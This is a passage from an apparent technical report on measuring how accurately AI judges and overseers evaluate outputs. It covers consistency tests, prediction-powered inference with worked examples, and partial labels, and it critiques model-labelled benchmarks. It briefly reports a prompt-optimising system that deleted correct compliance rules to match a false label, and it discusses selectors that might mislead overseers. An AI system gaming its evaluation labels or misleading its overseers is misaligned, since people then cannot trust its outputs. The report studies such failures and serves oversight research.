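
Even the most consistent models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Models may also change their verdict when they judge the same text again in the same order. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks.

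Contradictions set a lower limit on the number of mistakes, but no upper limit. If each pair has one correct verdict, a judge that gives different results in the two orders must be wrong at least once, so an instability of 25% means at least 12.5% of the verdicts are wrong. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself and may still be wrong most of the time. The same is true of a judge that calls every pair a tie, which would get a perfect score on both measures.

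Consistency can still help to choose between ordinary models. Among 13 such models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate on two benchmarks with known answers (correlations between 0.79 and 0.89), possibly because greater capability improves both. The relationship could disappear if developers trained or prompted a judge specifically for consistency. For example, asking judges to write their own rubric first reduced the two measures of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%, but a rubric that rewarded length would also make a judge more consistent.

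People were also inconsistent on the test. Their instability reached 33.2%, and on complex tasks about 6.5 of their 30 verdicts would have had to change to fit a ranking. If every pair had a correct verdict, at least 22% of their verdicts on those tasks were wrong. But some answers may have been so close in quality that their order decided the verdict, which would make those verdicts more arbitrary than mistaken. For such items, a judge's failure to match one person's rating is weak evidence against the judge.

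### A few trusted labels

Trusted labels from the real task avoid the problem of transfer, and a model can reduce the number needed. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, uses a model to judge every output and people to correct the model's average. Guerdan and colleagues describe it as increasingly common in AI evaluation. For the share of outputs that are acceptable, the basic estimate is

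model's average over all outputs + average of (true label − model's verdict) over the labelled sample

where "acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0. Suppose a model accepts 80% of 10,000 outputs, and experts label a random 200. The model wrongly accepted 24 of these and wrongly rejected 4. The correction is (4 − 24) / 200, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 70%. Its margin of error is about 5.1 points, compared with 6.4 for the 200 expert labels alone. It would take about 315 expert labels to get the same precision without the model.

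The model's errors do not bias the estimate, even if they follow a pattern, because the sample measures their average effect. This requires a random sample with correct labels. The method estimates only an average, so it does not show which of the other 9,800 verdicts are wrong.

With a poor judge, the basic method can be worse than using the expert labels alone. For example, if 92.5% of outputs are valid, and the judge accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones, its mistakes make the correction noisier than the labels. The basic method would then need about a third more labels to reach the same precision as the expert labels alone. A later version, PPI++, gives less weight to a poor judge. With the best possible weight, this judge would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 6%.

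Guerdan and colleagues also object that the method treats each human rating as the truth. If raters had to choose one of two reasonable answers, the method will correct the model towards that arbitrary choice. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this distortion.

In the theory by Vossler and colleagues, a judge's pass rates can rank systems but not show how accurate each one is. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues address this by using trusted labels to estimate how much valid and invalid feedback each of their 14 checkers accepts. Without labelling any of a new model's feedback, they can then estimate what share of it is valid. With five labelled sets of feedback, the largest error in this share was 1.2 percentage points. The largest error was 2.8 points for the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four checkers objected, and 4.8 points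 for a simple majority. The researchers also used labels to choose the four-objection threshold.

Like the rankings by pass rate, this correction assumes that a checker's error rates are the same for every model. If the checker is weak, small errors in the accepted share also cause large errors in the estimate. For a checker that accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, the estimated valid share is (accepted share − 0.75) / 0.21, so an error of two points in the accepted share changes the estimate by almost ten points. Using many checkers reduces random errors, but if the new model makes mistakes that all of them tend to miss, the estimate will be too high.

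Whichever method they use, people have to label some of the cases that the selector did not choose. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by the UK AI Security Institute and others, gives an example with records of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. The researchers searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", then read the records themselves and found clear refusals without any of these words. Checking only the search results would have missed all of these refusals, which is the selective labels problem again. Even if a random sample of 100 from 1,200 records that did not match the search contained no refusals, there could still be about 36 among the 1,200.

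The guide also recommends sampling rare but important cases more often. This is sensible, but reviewers then need to weight each group by its share of all conversations to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis, and reviewers read 100 of these and 100 others. If they find errors in 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, the estimated overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%, although 20% of the conversations they read contained errors.

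### Labels that rule an option out

Where specialists can only exclude wrong answers, an organisation can use the estimate by Yin and colleagues described earlier. If a system picks the ruled-out option at a rate r, its accuracy A on questions with K options is

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With four options and a rate of 10%, this is 70%.

These partial labels contain less information than ordinary ones, because two thirds of the system's mistakes go unnoticed. To get an equally precise estimate, the number of partial labels must be

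1 + (K − 2) / A

times the number of ordinary labels. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, this is about 3.9, so 771 partial labels do the work of 200 ordinary ones. With ten options it is about 12.4.

The number of questions needed is actually lower, because a randomly chosen specialist will sometimes find that the answer is in their own field. With four options, this happens for a quarter of the questions, and each of those gets an ordinary label. 1,000 questions therefore provide 250 ordinary labels and 750 partial ones, which together are worth about 444 ordinary labels at 70% accuracy.

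The estimate is sensitive to specialists' mistakes. Suppose the true accuracy is 70%, but 5% of the partial labels rule out the right answer, and these mistakes are unrelated to the system's own. The system then picks the ruled-out option 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 13% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 61%. Collecting more labels would not correct this error. Before relying on the method, an organisation would need to check the specialists on questions with known answers.

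### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labels needed for the real task | Main assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | None | The selector and overseers do as well on the real task as on the test | Failures on harder or different cases |
| Planted errors | Confirmation that each edit had the intended effect | Real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
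| Agreement with people | Human ratings of a sample | The ratings are right, and surface features do not predict them | Mistakes that people share with the judge |
| Consistency tests | None | Judges that contradict themselves less are more accurate | Mistakes that the judge repeats consistently |
| Prediction-powered inference | True labels for a random sample | The sample is random and its labels are right | Which unlabelled verdicts are wrong, and rare failures |
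| Ruled-out options | One excluded option per question | Specialists never exclude the right answer, and each wrong option is equally likely to come up | Which answers are wrong, and rare failures |

Several of these methods can be useful together because they make different assumptions. Consistency tests are an easy way to remove a judge that often contradicts itself, and planted errors can show whether the remaining judges react to the right things. Neither can estimate how often a selector misleads overseers on the real task, so some of the budget has to go towards labelling a random sample of real cases.

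### Benchmarks that models helped to label

In the code benchmark from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, only 15 of the 54 directories have human scores. A model scored the rest, after the developers tuned it to within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. They measured that error on the same 15 directories they used for tuning, so it could be larger on the other 39. Even 0.3 is large compared with the 0.04 improvement that led the system to adopt an empty rubric. All the judges in the paper belong to one model family, and if the model that supplied the labels does too, a judge could score well by sharing that model's mistakes. Reporting results separately for the 15 human-scored directories would help, although a sample that small can reveal only large differences.

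Human labels can also be wrong. In another part of the same project, the software that loaded contract reviewers' decisions reversed some of them. The system improving the prompt then deleted correct compliance rules to match a false label. Occasionally checking the stored labels against the original decisions could catch this kind of error.

Two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled the 800 review claims in *Peerify* by reading the discussion between each paper's authors and reviewers and deciding whether it supported the claim. Their labels matched human labels on 90.3% of the 300 claims that the developers checked by hand, and only 1% of the labels were complete reversals.

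The paper calls these labels automated, but a person decided whenever the two models disagreed. The reported rates suggest that this happened for about 40% of claims, so the 90.3% accuracy partly reflects human decisions. If the same share applies to the 300 claims, the models agreed on about 180 of them. In the worst case, all 29 errors are among those 180, and 16% of the labels the models agreed on are wrong.

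The same two models also labelled each claim from the paper alone, again with a person settling disagreements. The benchmark includes a "high agreement" subset of the 175 claims that received the same label from the paper as from the discussion. The developers argue that reaching the same label from different evidence suggests that the claim is clear. But about 163 of the 800 claims would match even if the two sets of labels were unrelated, given how often each label occurs in each set, so most of these matches could be coincidences. The two sets also seem to measure different things. A paper often does not contain enough information to settle a claim, and 359 claims were labelled "not determined" from the paper alone, compared with 84 from the discussion.
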